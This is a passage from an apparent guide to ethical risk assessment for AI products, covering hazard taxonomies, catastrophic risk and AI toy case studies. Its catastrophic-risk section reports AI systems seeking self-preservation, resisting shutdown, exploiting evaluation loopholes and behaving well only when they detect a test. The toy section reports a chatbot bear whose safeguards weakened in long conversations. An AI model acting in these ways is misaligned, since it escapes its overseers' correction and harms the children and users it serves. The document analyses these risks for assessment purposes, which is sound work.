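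"I missed you" fits most naturally into this scheme as a trivial piece of false knowledge. "Stay in with me today" would be a plan for action and would deserve more attention. Sorting by output suits a machine that can unlock a front door or order medicine, because the damage depends on what the output sets in motion. It suits Joan's case badly, because she is losing her friends through many sentences that are harmless on their own.

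| List | What it sorts by | Where "I missed you" goes |
|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 (2016) | Partly who suffers, partly where the trouble starts | Societal: deception, perhaps addiction |
| Winfield's four kinds of harm | The damage done | Psychological harm |
| *Ethically Aligned Design* | Principle breached | Well-being, or misuse if someone exploits her attachment |
| EU assessment list | Requirement breached | Human agency and oversight |
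| UNESCO's assessment | Principle breached | Transparency or human oversight |
| P3396, in the 2025 proposal | Kind of output | Knowledge-level information |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Cause, intent and timing | Human, unintentional, after deployment |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Mostly the type of hazard or harm | Overreliance and unsafe use |

### What the documents cover

Researchers began by counting sets of ethical principles rather than hazards. In December 2017 Winfield knew of ten sets for robotics and AI, seven of them published that year. By late 2019 the total in his slides was at least 25.

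Anna Jobin and colleagues (2019) made the best-known count of the principles in AI ethics guidelines. They searched systematically, found 84 guidelines and coded them by hand. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Sustainability appeared in only 14 and solidarity in 6. No principle appeared in all 84, and the same word often had different meanings in different guidelines.

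Thilo Hagendorff (2020) compared 22 major guidelines and found accountability, privacy and fairness in about four-fifths of them. He suggested that these values are common because engineers can readily express them in mathematics and address them with a technical fix. By contrast, few guidelines dealt with the hidden social and ecological harms of AI. In Corrêa and colleagues' later survey of 200 documents, the largest of the three, transparency again ranked first.

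Those surveys are now mainly of historical interest, and they measured values rather than hazards. An assessor who starts from the principle of privacy can easily identify a leaking microphone as a hazard, but would find it harder to get from any of the popular principles to the hazard of a robot so pleasant that people struggle to leave it.

The current figures from Slattery and colleagues concern risks directly:

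| Domain | Subdomains | Documents that mention it | Share of all risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 78% | 26% |
| Socio-economic and environmental harm | 6 | 77% | 19% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 73% | 16% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 70% | 14% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 67% | 13% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 52% | 7% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 47% | 5% |

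This ranking favours broad domains, because a document counts towards a domain if it mentions any of its subdomains, and the top two domains have six each. No single subdomain of socio-economic and environmental harm appears in half of the documents. The most common are inequality and worse jobs (44 per cent), the concentration of power (41 per cent) and environmental harm (38 per cent).

The subdomains give a fairer picture. Only five of the 24 appear in more than half of the documents: unfair discrimination (63 per cent); cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60); loss of privacy (56); systems that lack capability or robustness (56); and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (51). AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes appears in 49 per cent, and overreliance, the heading that covers Joan, in 33 per cent. The least covered subdomains are unequal performance across groups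 (16), pollution of the information ecosystem (16), risks from several AI systems interacting (7) and the welfare of AI systems (3). The average document covers 8 subdomains and the most thorough covers 20.

Attention to human-computer interaction is growing. When the database opened in 2024 with 43 documents, ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported that 41 per cent of them considered it. The figure is now 52 per cent, and about two-thirds of the 31 documents added since then mention it, according to a count from the published coding. The share that mentions misinformation has risen only slightly, from 44 to 47 per cent.

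These counts do not measure ethics guidance itself. The 74 documents include nothing from BSI, IEEE, UNESCO or the EU expert group. Slattery and colleagues looked for documents that propose a classification of risks and excluded those mainly about how to assess them. The stated subject is large language models or generative AI in 23 of the documents, and robots in very few. One person coded each risk, and nobody outside the team has yet tested whether other coders would agree. Each risk went only into the subdomain that fitted it best, so if an author described affectionate robots as a problem of deception, that risk might not have been counted under overreliance.

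Thin coverage of a category also does not show that the risk has been overlooked. Neil Thompson, who heads the MIT lab behind the database, told MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, that the team wanted to notice when everyone concentrates on one type of risk and overlooks others of similar importance. The database cannot show which risks are similarly important, because it does not record how likely or severe they are. Few documents mention the welfare of AI systems, which could be an oversight or a reasonable judgement. The thin coverage of overreliance seems more likely to be an oversight, since people already use companion robots and chatbots and can become dependent on them.

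Government documents tend to emphasise technical matters. The MIT AI Risk Repository team had a language model rate roughly 1,000 of them against the same 24 subdomains. Security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of capability, privacy and lack of transparency were covered best. The five subdomains with the least coverage were environmental harm, the concentration of power, the devaluation of human work, AI welfare and interacting systems. Most of the documents are from the US federal government, and many are only proposals. The team also found that the model tended to record coverage wherever a text used the language of governance, which may partly explain why governance failure ranked so high.

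Keyword counts need even more caution. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a doctoral dissertation in business management, compares documents from the EU, the United States, China and IEEE, and counts the types of risk assessment that IEEE's documents mention. It sorts the material into six dimensions, including ethical principles, regulatory approaches and risk management, and reports shares of mentions. For example, cross-border data flows make up 32.6 per cent of the EU's mentions under "global considerations". Such a share rises whenever one long document repeats a term, and it does not show how many documents cover a subject or how well they cover it. Du's dimensions also describe how AI is governed more than how it causes harm, so the IEEE count is not evidence that IEEE neglects deception or favours privacy.

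### How a list steers an assessor

Almost any list will include discrimination, privacy, security and technical failure, but it may omit emotional dependence, loss of autonomy and environmental damage. A team is more likely to miss a hazard that has no heading. Even the longest lists have gaps because of how they were built. Slattery and colleagues built their domain taxonomy by taking an existing list of language model risks and adding headings for whatever did not fit. They acknowledge that a starting framework acts as a "lens".

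As a result, none of the 24 subdomains is about a moving machine injuring somebody. Slattery and colleagues recommend the subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, but a team that used them for Joan's robot would not be prompted to ask whether she might trip over it in the dark. The nearest heading is lack of capability or robustness, but a robot can trip its owner while working as intended. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a better starting point for robots, a framework by Perlo and colleagues for AI with a physical body. The framework divides risks into informational, economic, social and physical.

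An assessor can also decide too soon that a heading has been covered. Slattery and colleagues observe that "privacy" may refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Neither meaning covers Joan's daughter looking in on her mother by video. A team could encrypt the robot's recordings, prevent government surveillance and mark privacy as addressed without asking whether Joan minds her daughter watching her eat breakfast.

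Lists drawn from real events avoid some of this because they start from what went wrong rather than from a principle. The same update describes a study by Li and colleagues of 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI, which records separately what the harm was, how it came about and who suffered it. An assessor who records all three depends less on any one heading. But such a list can contain only what somebody reported, so it would probably leave out an old woman who stops seeing her neighbour.

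Galdon Clavell and colleagues' entry on leaked personal data includes the mechanism by which one customer's information reaches another, even though Eticas has not yet developed a test for it. Any team could record untested hazards in this way. A team assessing Joan's robot, for example, could write "emotional dependence: not examined". This takes little effort and keeps later readers from assuming that the team checked for the hazard and found no problem.

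It also helps to use two lists that sort hazards differently. The team could go through each row of BSI's table and ask who might cause the harm and whether they would intend it. Under privacy, the team would then identify the daughter as well as the hacker. Under deception, it would identify the fraudster and also the designer who wrote "I missed you" and thought it was kind.

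## Deciding whether catastrophic risk belongs in the assessment

Some lists of AI hazards include an entry for AI that acts against human wishes on a scale nobody can reverse. This is one kind of catastrophic risk, the risk of very large and possibly irreversible harm. Another is a pandemic engineered with AI's help. Joan's care robot is not going to cause either, but it may run on a model that its manufacturer rents from a large AI developer, and that developer probably assesses the model for catastrophic risks. The robot's team has to decide whether the entry belongs in its own assessment, in the developer's, or in both.

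### The chapter that IEEE left out

IEEE once treated catastrophic risk as an ordinary part of ethics guidance. The December 2016 draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* gave one of its eight sections to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can learn and plan across many fields as well as people can) and superintelligence (AI that would far outdo people). The chairs of the section's committee were Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, two organisations that work on catastrophic risk.

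The committee warned that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. Developers give a system an objective, often a score to maximise, and if they specify it badly, the system can score well by doing something they never wanted. The unintended behaviours IEEE lists include taking control of the channel that delivers the system's reward, failing in conditions unlike its training, and trying dangerous actions while still learning. The committee also cites an argument by Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro that a sufficiently capable system will tend to acquire resources and preserve itself, because both help with almost any objective. If Joan's robot earned its score from minutes of conversation, switching it off would stop it from earning more. A robot that can only chat could do little more than ask to be left on, while a system that can copy its own software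 might keep a copy running elsewhere.

The committee's second warning was that safety is hard to add late. Its example is the programming language C, whose designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This saved memory but made it easy for a program to write past the end of the space set aside for the text, an error attackers have exploited ever since. By the time people understood the problem, too much software depended on the design to change it easily.

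The committee therefore wanted researchers to adopt a "safety mindset", a term from computer security for the habit of looking for ways a system could fail or be abused. It also wanted them to build systems whose reasoning operators can understand, and to test those systems in secure environments. The systems should be "corrigible", meaning that they let operators shut them down and modify them, and help when doing so is difficult.

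The committee uses "safe by design" to mean that, if everything goes to plan, a system's external restraints turn out to be unnecessary. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators is not safe by design just because someone has blocked the actions it would need. By this test, a talking toy that works to keep a child in conversation is poorly designed even if a timer cuts it off after twenty minutes. The committee still recommends tripwires, monitors, limits on a system's actions and sealed environments, but as a second line of defence.

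The committee's last major recommendation was that any group trying to build very capable systems should have a review board of impartial experts who follow the project from the start. The board and the researchers should agree in advance which events trigger a special review, such as a system far exceeding expectations, improving itself rapidly or resisting correction. Agreeing early matters because researchers tend to be optimistic about their own work, as the committee points out, and a team that has just had a surprisingly good result is badly placed to judge whether it is alarming.

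The chapter recommends design choices, along with reviews triggered by observable events. Assessors can apply these recommendations without estimating the probability of superintelligence, which makes the chapter more usable than its title suggests.

Shutdown needs more thought than the chapter gives it, though. Emil Vlad, an engineer whose comments on the second draft appear in IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*, pointed out that some automated systems cause accidents by stopping. An aircraft's flight management system, for example, has to keep working in a reduced mode. Joan's robot is a milder case, since switching it off also stops the reminders to take her tablets. Vlad also asked IEEE to say plainly that autonomous systems are a subset of automated ones, so that engineers would extend existing safety practice instead of reinventing it.

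The 2017 draft kept the chapter, but the 2019 edition dropped it, along with chapters on autonomous weapons and extended reality (virtual and augmented environments). IEEE cited "timing reasons" and said the chapters might appear later, in the book or elsewhere, once they had passed review.

The extended reality chapter came out in the first half of 2020 (IEEE, 2020), but the weapons chapter was still under development in November 2021, according to *Penn GRASP Lab Initiative on Social Implications of Autonomous Military Systems* (Miracchi, Horowitz and Koditschek, 2021). By then the IEEE Standards Association had issued a separate report on autonomous weapons. In 2024 IEEE published a 63-page white paper on military uses, *A Framework for Human Decision-Making*. Its catalogue entry says it builds on *Ethically Aligned Design*, which the entry dates to 2019, but the link leads to the 2017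 draft, which still has the weapons chapter.

There is no sign that IEEE published a finished version of the superintelligence chapter. Its description of Global Initiative 2.0 does not mention one, although it calls for "Safety by Design" and a "Safety First Principle".

IEEE thanked the committee for its continuing work and also held back extended reality, which hardly anyone considers far-fetched, so the omission should not be read as a judgment on catastrophic risk. The practical effect is still much the same as a rejection, because a designer who opens the 2019 edition finds the eight principles and a good deal about well-being, but no chapter on what to do if a system resists correction.

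### The Asilomar principles and the EU guidelines

The Future of Life Institute took the opposite course. Its 23 Asilomar principles came from a conference in California in January 2017, and a California resolution on LegiScan reprints them. The last five are under the heading "Longer-Term Issues". One advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, because experts disagree about them. Another calls for strict controls on systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves. The principle on risks calls for "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact", especially for catastrophic risks and existential ones, which threaten humanity's survival.

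The word "commensurate" is difficult for a risk assessor to apply. In *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, Conn (2017) asked six researchers about this principle. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, defended it by arguing that even a small probability becomes very important when multiplied across everyone alive. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, thought this multiplication was the problem. He imagined a catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001 per cent and warned that the large numbers would "break the formula".

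The arithmetic supports him. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, Lin's probability gives 80 expected deaths, far more than a toymaker would expect from a faulty battery. On that figure, the toymaker should neglect the battery and work on preventing the catastrophe. If the probability is a thousand times lower, the expected number falls to 0.08 and the battery is probably the greater risk. Nobody has evidence that could show which probability is right, so the ranking depends on a guess.

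Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered Conn what seems to be the best answer. He would give each risk attention according to how much good that attention can do, which sometimes means working on a smaller risk because little can be done about the larger one. Soares took catastrophic risk seriously and wanted a stronger principle than the one at Asilomar. But his rule also explains why a toymaker should spend its time on battery hazards rather than catastrophic risk.

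The European Commission's expert group was more hesitant. When it published its draft guidelines in December 2018, its members had not reached consensus on the section about critical concerns. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2019) lists these concerns as identifying people without their consent, covert AI systems, scoring citizens, lethal autonomous weapons and "potential longer-term concerns". The examples of longer-term concerns were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The group asked the public for help with this section especially, and the whole consultation drew over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018).

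The final version of April 2019 kept the heading but weakened the content. It moved the named examples to a footnote, which adds that many people consider them unrealistic. The main text calls for regular assessment of such concerns because they could have a high impact and are very uncertain, but it does not say who should do the assessing. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained that month in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the group had softened the "red lines" he had worked on into "critical concerns". One of those red lines was against AI that people can no longer understand and control.

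One practical remnant survived in the group's 2020 checklist, which includes a question about whether a system has a stop button or another procedure for safely aborting an operation. A toymaker can answer that question, and such a procedure is a small version of the shutdown that the IEEE committee wanted.

### How developers and governments assess catastrophic risk now

In 2019 it was reasonable to ask who could assess a system that did not yet exist. Developers have since built general-purpose models that can write software, answer scientific questions and operate other programs, and assessing catastrophic risk has become a specialised job with its own documents.

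The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers meet their duties under the Act. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to assess four systemic risks in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
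- loss of human control over a model
- help with large cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Signatories must also look for other risks, including those to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The procedure follows the same loop as a machinery risk assessment, including estimates of probability and severity. The evidence, however, comes from expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), tests of dangerous abilities and monitoring after release.

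Large developers had begun writing their own safety frameworks before the code appeared. Most of these frameworks use thresholds. The company names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, tests each new model for it, and commits to particular safeguards if the model has it. This avoids Lin's problem much as the IEEE chapter did, because the company acts on what a model can do and does not have to guess how likely a catastrophe is.

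The frameworks cover only some risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks an ability only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These criteria suit a bioweapon but exclude almost all the concerns raised in ethics guidance. They would exclude even a million cases like Joan's, in which the isolation is gradual and friends might still come back. Companies can also revise their own rules. The same version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

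The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts contributed to, covers a wider range of risks, from biological weapons and loss of control to unreliable systems and effects on jobs and human autonomy. Under autonomy, it discusses companion apps, which have tens of millions of users, and reports that a small share of those users show signs of greater loneliness and less contact with other people. The report therefore includes both Joan's problem and the end of human control, but it summarises research and gives no guidance on how to rank the two.

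### The 2016 warnings and the evidence from 2026

Some of what the IEEE committee described in future systems has now happened on a small scale. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit loopholes in the tests used to evaluate them more often than before. This resembles the committee's first warning, since the models score well without doing what their developers wanted.

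According to the same report, models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. This complicates the committee's advice to test systems in secure environments, because a test will not reveal that a model behaves well only when it recognises one, and such a model is not safe by design.

The warning that danger grows with capability is harder to check. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

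Developers have adopted something like the committee's triggers, since the thresholds in their safety frameworks also set in advance which results require action. The committee also wanted models that would not resist being halted, which is much harder to demonstrate, particularly if a model can detect that the halt is a test.

This evidence makes it hard to dismiss catastrophic risk as science fiction, as a reader of the EU footnote could fairly have done in 2019, but it does not prove that a catastrophe is likely.

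### One register, two processes, or a distraction

A risk register is a team's running list of risks, with an owner and a rating for each. People disagree about whether catastrophic risks belong in the same register as the others.

The best argument for a single register is that separate ones leave gaps. A developer with criteria like OpenAI's looks for sudden, enormous harms, while a toymaker looks for harm to individual children. Suppose ten million children grow up confiding in toys that run on the same model and become slightly worse at making friends. The developer's register would miss this harm because it is too slow, and the toymaker's would miss it because it is too widely spread. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that even an existential catastrophe could build up in this way, from many smaller social harms that weaken a society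 until a shock brings it down. If she is right, separate registers would split the assessment of a single risk.

Supporters of separate processes can accept that and still object to mixing the work. To find out whether a model helps with bioweapons, a developer needs biologists and secure facilities, and it cannot publish the results in full. A toymaker has no such staff or facilities, and usually cannot inspect the internals of the model it rents. A single register also needs a single scale. If human extinction is at the top, a child's burned hand and a leaked recording both end up near the bottom, where the ratings no longer help anyone choose between them. Lin's arithmetic supports the same objection, since one speculative entry can outweigh all the others.

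The third view is that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from people AI is already harming. Dan Weld, a computer scientist, made a careful version of this argument to Conn. He supported research on long-term risks but worried that it distracts from harms that will arrive sooner. He compared AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best Go players but could hurt nobody, with Knight Capital's much less intelligent trading system, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes. He thought the immediate danger depends less on a system's intelligence than on what it has the power to do and what limits its behaviour.

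Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made the political case in March 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. They argued that talk of hypothetical powerful minds obscures the companies that exploit workers, take data and concentrate power today. On this view, focusing on hypothetical dangers does more than divert time and money. If regulators come to see the machine as the danger, its makers can present themselves as protectors and avoid questions about present harms, such as those to the loan applicants they turned down.

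The claim about attention can be partly tested. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants were consistently more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

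This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that the public has a fixed stock of worry. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because a government office with twelve staff has a fixed number of working hours, and a survey of newspaper readers cannot show how the office spends them. The evidence also doesn't address Gebru and Bender's point about who gets to define the problem.

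AI safety and AI ethics researchers seem to work mostly apart. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers on the two fields from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and about 5 per cent of the papers accounted for over 85 per cent of the links between the two. These figures are based on co-authorship, so they do not show how often the fields cite each other. Nor does separation show that one field is crowding out the other, since both may be growing. The more likely harm is that each rediscovers what the other already knows.

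For most products, separate processes with an explicit handover seem best. The argument about gaps is strong and shows that somebody must pass information between the registers, but this doesn't require merging them. The crowding-out argument is a good reason to keep extinction off a toymaker's rating scale, but a weak one for a model developer to stop testing its models for bioweapons risk.

### What the maker of a single product can assess

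A toymaker cannot estimate the chance that humanity loses control of AI, and making up a number would not improve its assessment. But it can find out which model its robot teddy bear runs on, whether the model's developer publishes a safety framework and test results, and whether those tests covered anything like conversation with a child, which they often will not have. A model that passed every test for weapons and cyberattacks may still be a bad companion for a six-year-old, so the developer's assessment cannot replace the toymaker's own.

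Weld's remark about power is the most useful guide to the rest. A bear that can only talk can do limited damage, however capable its model. If the bear can also browse the web, buy things or unlock the front door, the toymaker has given a general-purpose model new ways to act, and the model's developer may never have tested it with them. The team should list these powers and ask what would happen if the model misused each one.

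Scale also belongs on the list, because every bear may receive the same update on the same night. A fault that would be a nuisance in one bedroom could then reach a hundred thousand at once. The team can work out how many bears would receive a faulty update before anyone noticed the fault, and whether it can return them all to the previous version.

The IEEE committee's triggers for repeating an assessment also work at this scale. The toymaker could decide before launch to repeat the assessment if the developer replaces the model, if the bear gains a new capability, or if children talk to it for twice as long as expected. It should also check that a parent can switch the bear off and that the bear does not beg the child to switch it back on.

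The toymaker doesn't know enough to write "Catastrophic risk: none" in its assessment. It can accurately write "Catastrophic risk from the underlying model: assessed by its developer, not by us", and the team can add the date of the developer's report and the name of the person who will read the next one.

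## Carrying out an ethical risk assessment: a robot teddy bear and the toys that followed

A toymaker that wants an example of an ethical risk assessment can work from Winfield and Winkle's 2020 assessment of RoboTed, their imaginary teddy bear. Consumer groups have since tested chatbot toys that parents can buy, so readers can check the assessment against what real toys did. New York has also banned the sale of such toys.

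### From specification to hazards

According to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*, the standard refers its users to three others, on machine risk assessment, risk management and robot vocabulary. Winfield and Winkle condense the safety engineers' loop into three stages: identifying the hazards, judging the risks and deciding on measures.

The assessment has to start with a description of the robot. RoboTed recognises its owner's face, turns towards her, and responds to hugs and tickles. It tells stories, which the child can interrupt with questions, and sings songs that she can learn. It also acts as a child minder, letting parents elsewhere watch, listen and speak through it. To do this, the bear needs a Wi-Fi connection, cameras for eyes, a chatbot that runs on remote servers, and motorised arms and legs that let it shuffle and crawl. Winfield and Winkle based RoboTed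 on Teddy, the robot bear in Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, but gave it more limited abilities, closer to what engineers could build.

Most of the hazards follow from a feature in that description. The bear crawls, so somebody can trip over it, and it has cameras, so a thief can obtain pictures of the child's home. Winfield and Winkle sorted the hazards into four groups, which only partly match the four in BS 8611.

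| Group | Hazard | Level | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Someone trips over the crawling bear | Medium | A crawling sound |
| Physical | The battery overheats or catches fire | Medium | Consumer rechargeable batteries instead of lithium-ion |
| Psychological | Addiction: the child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | Explore a "needs to sleep now" function |
| Psychological | Deception: the child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | No language that suggests feelings |
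| Psychological | Over-trust by the child, who cannot tell whether her parents are listening | High | A notice when child-minding starts; the parents' own voices |
| Psychological | Over-trust by parents, who rely on the child minder | High | Remove the child-minding function |
| Psychological | Uncanny Valley: the child finds the bear frightening | Low | A cartoon voice; early trials with children |
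| Privacy and security | Hackers reach the sensors and controls | High | Strong encryption and good password protection |
| Privacy and security | Thieves obtain images and voice recordings | Medium | Immediate deletion that an auditor can check |
| Privacy and security | Lack of transparency: no data for investigating an accident | High | A secure data recorder inside the bear |
| Environmental | Unsustainable materials | Medium | Sustainable fur, little plastic |
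| Environmental | Faults that nobody can repair | Medium | Replaceable parts, above all the battery |
| Environmental | Old bears end up in landfill | Medium | Parts and materials that are easy to recycle |

The Uncanny Valley is the unease people can feel towards something that is almost lifelike. Winfield and Winkle thought it unlikely here, because the bear does not look human and children already know teddy bears.

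At least five of the thirteen hazards came from outside BS 8611: the Uncanny Valley, weak security, lack of transparency, repair problems and recycling problems. Two of those five are rated high, so a team that took its hazards only from the standard would have missed half of the most pressing ones. Winfield and Winkle call the standard's list an excellent starting point, and their table is a good reason to treat it as only a starting point.

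### How the assessment changed the bear

The biggest change was to remove the child minder function, which creates two hazards. A child might tell the bear a secret, believing nobody else can hear, while her parents are watching. Or she might tell it something she is too embarrassed to tell her parents directly, hoping they are listening, when the bear is running on its own. Designers could address both hazards by making it obvious whether her parents are connected, for instance by letting her hear their real voices.

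The parents' hazard is harder to fix. They may come to rely on the bear to look after the child, and a clearer signal or a better camera would not prevent this. If anything, they would rely on the function more if it worked better. Winfield and Winkle concluded that the designers should remove the function.

Removing it also affects other entries in the table. The child no longer has to work out whether her parents are listening, so the measure against her over-trust becomes unnecessary. A hacker loses a ready-made channel for watching and talking to her, although the cameras stay in place to recognise her face. The table shows none of this because Winfield and Winkle do not rate the hazards again after the change. A real team would need that second rating to know how much risk was left.

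Some of the other measures conflict with each other. The designers are to stop the chatbot from saying things like "I like you", since such phrases suggest feelings. But a bear that says it needs to sleep also suggests it has an inner life, and a small child might feel guilty about keeping it awake. A plain "playtime is over" would limit the hours just as well. The rule that personal data must disappear immediately after use is also hard to reconcile with a recorder that keeps the last few hours of what the bear did. Storing the recording only inside the bear reduces that conflict but doesn't fully remove it. A team that fills in a table row by row can easily overlook such conflicts, so it has to compare the measures with each other before it finishes.

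Winfield and Winkle acknowledge that the method is subjective, and they think it works only if the team is willing to be critical and imaginative about what could go wrong. There are no agreed measures for over-trust or the Uncanny Valley, so the "high" rating for over-trust is the judgement of two researchers, not a test result. Children from different cultures may also react differently to the same bear. Winfield and Winkle advise designers to consult users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds rather than rely on their own judgement, and to have psychologists or social scientists frame the questions and interpret the answers. They also want the team to repeat the assessment as the product goes through trials.

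### Kumma

Kumma is a $99 plush bear with a speaker and a chatbot, made by the Singapore-based company FoloToy. US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group that has published an annual report on dangerous toys for forty years, bought a Kumma and three other AI toys in 2025. One of the four could not stay connected to the internet long enough to test. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group tested the other three for unsuitable content, features that prolong play, privacy and parental controls. The three were Kumma; Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with a face on its screen; and Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio and unrelated to the AI model of the same name.

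In short conversations, all three toys tended to avoid answering questions about sex, drugs and violence. Kumma was the least consistent. In its default setting, it told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes adding that they should ask an adult. When the researchers switched it to a different language model, it explained step by step how to strike a match.

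Kumma's safeguards did much worse in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. The bear discussed sex in graphic detail and brought up sexual topics that the researchers had not mentioned. It was then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. That August, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on.

All the testers were adults, and in some conversations they kept pressing. Murray and colleagues accept that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way, and the toys did not always give the same answer twice. The tests are therefore good evidence of what Kumma could say but weak evidence of how often a child would hear it. Still, a child might not have to try very hard, since R.J. Cross, one of the testers, told the *New York Times* that very basic prompts were enough. In one example from that interview, reprinted in The Star's *An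 AI toy bear speaks of sex, knives and pills*, a tester asked Kumma where to find a match and the bear recommended dating apps.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after the report came out, and FoloToy withdrew the bear for a safety audit. By 27 November, two weeks after the date on the report, Kumma was on sale again. PIRG told Combs (2025) that the company had made changes after the audit. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that when the group tested Kumma again in December, the bear no longer explained how to light matches or talked about kink. If FoloToy could make these repairs in two weeks under public pressure, it could probably have made them before it first sold the bear.

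### RoboTed's hazards in real toys

Murray and colleagues did not set out to check Winfield and Winkle's predictions, but their findings cover most of the same ground.

| RoboTed's hazard | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| Addiction | Miko 3 gave a daily bonus for playing; Miko 3 and Grok sometimes discouraged the user from leaving |
| Deception | Miko 3 said it would feel sad if the user went away |
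| Over-trust by the child | Not tested, but the testers warn that a child may confide in a "friend" without realising that a company is behind it |
| Over-trust by parents | Miko's app gave too low a figure for playing time, and its time limit did not stop the robot |
| Weak security | Kumma's set-up relied on an unsecured hotspot |
| Privacy | Grok recorded all speech nearby while it was on; Miko's policy allows storage of biometric data for up to three years; Kumma worked without any parental consent |
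| Lack of transparency | Kumma gave parents no record of conversations, while Grok gave full transcripts |
| Uncanny Valley, physical and environmental hazards | Not tested in these toys |
| Harmful speech (no entry for RoboTed) | Kumma explained where to find dangerous objects and discussed sex |

Deception was the most accurate prediction. Miko 3 told one tester, "You mean a lot to me", the kind of sentence RoboTed's designers were supposed to rule out. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, found toys that agreed when a child called them a best friend. All four of the toys that PIRG bought presented themselves as the user's friend or buddy. Four toys are a small sample, and "buddy" is a milder claim than "I would feel very sad". But if the levels in RoboTed's table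 stand for likelihood, "medium" now looks too low for deception.

Winfield and Winkle worried that parents would trust a bear too much and leave it in charge of a child. With Miko 3, parents could also trust the controls too much, a form of over-trust that Winfield and Winkle had not described. In a week when the researchers used the robot for over an hour, the app reported 19 minutes. The researchers then paid for a subscription that advertised screen-time limits and set a limit of half an hour a day, but the robot kept working past it because the limit applied only to the children's section of the phone app.

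Parents who can read every transcript of their child's conversations with Grok have a good chance of noticing if the toy says something harmful. But this requires Curio to keep the transcripts, normally for 90 days, and it means the child can't talk to the toy in private. A designer of RoboTed would face the same conflict, because Winfield and Winkle's rule of immediate deletion protects a child's recordings from thieves but leaves her parents knowing less about what the toy has said.

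RoboTed's table omits the commercial hazard of a toy promoting paid features to children. After each exchange, Miko 3 displayed four suggestions for what to do next, and the last was sometimes a Disney or Barbie feature that required a subscription at $14.99 a month. Children whose parents had not subscribed also saw these suggestions and could be expected to ask for the features. BS 8611 has a group for commercial and financial hazards, but Winfield and Winkle did not use it as one of their four headings. If they had, they might have asked how the manufacturer would make money from the bear after the sale.

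The more serious gap is harmful speech. Winfield and Winkle considered what the bear would say only as a matter of deception, so their rule covers only talk about feelings. Even if FoloToy had applied every measure in the RoboTed table, including encrypted communications, replaceable parts and no talk of liking anyone, Kumma could still have told a five-year-old where to find knives.

The omission is understandable, because earlier talking toys kept to a script. Mattel's Hello Barbie, launched in 2015, picked its replies from thousands of lines that people had written, so the company could read every sentence before a child heard it. A generative chatbot composes new answers, which nobody can check in advance. The description of RoboTed mentions only "conversational AI", so it is unclear which kind Winfield and Winkle had in mind in 2020. But they did let the bear take questions during a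 story, and it would have been natural to ask what happens when a child hears about a dragon and wants to know how to make fire. More structured techniques, such as the safety-engineering exercises that *EHAZOP* adapts to ethical hazards, might have led them to that question.

The sleep function, one of the existing measures, was meant to prevent obsessive play, but it would also have ended conversations before the chatbot's safeguards had much time to weaken.

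### Purrble and the hospital robot

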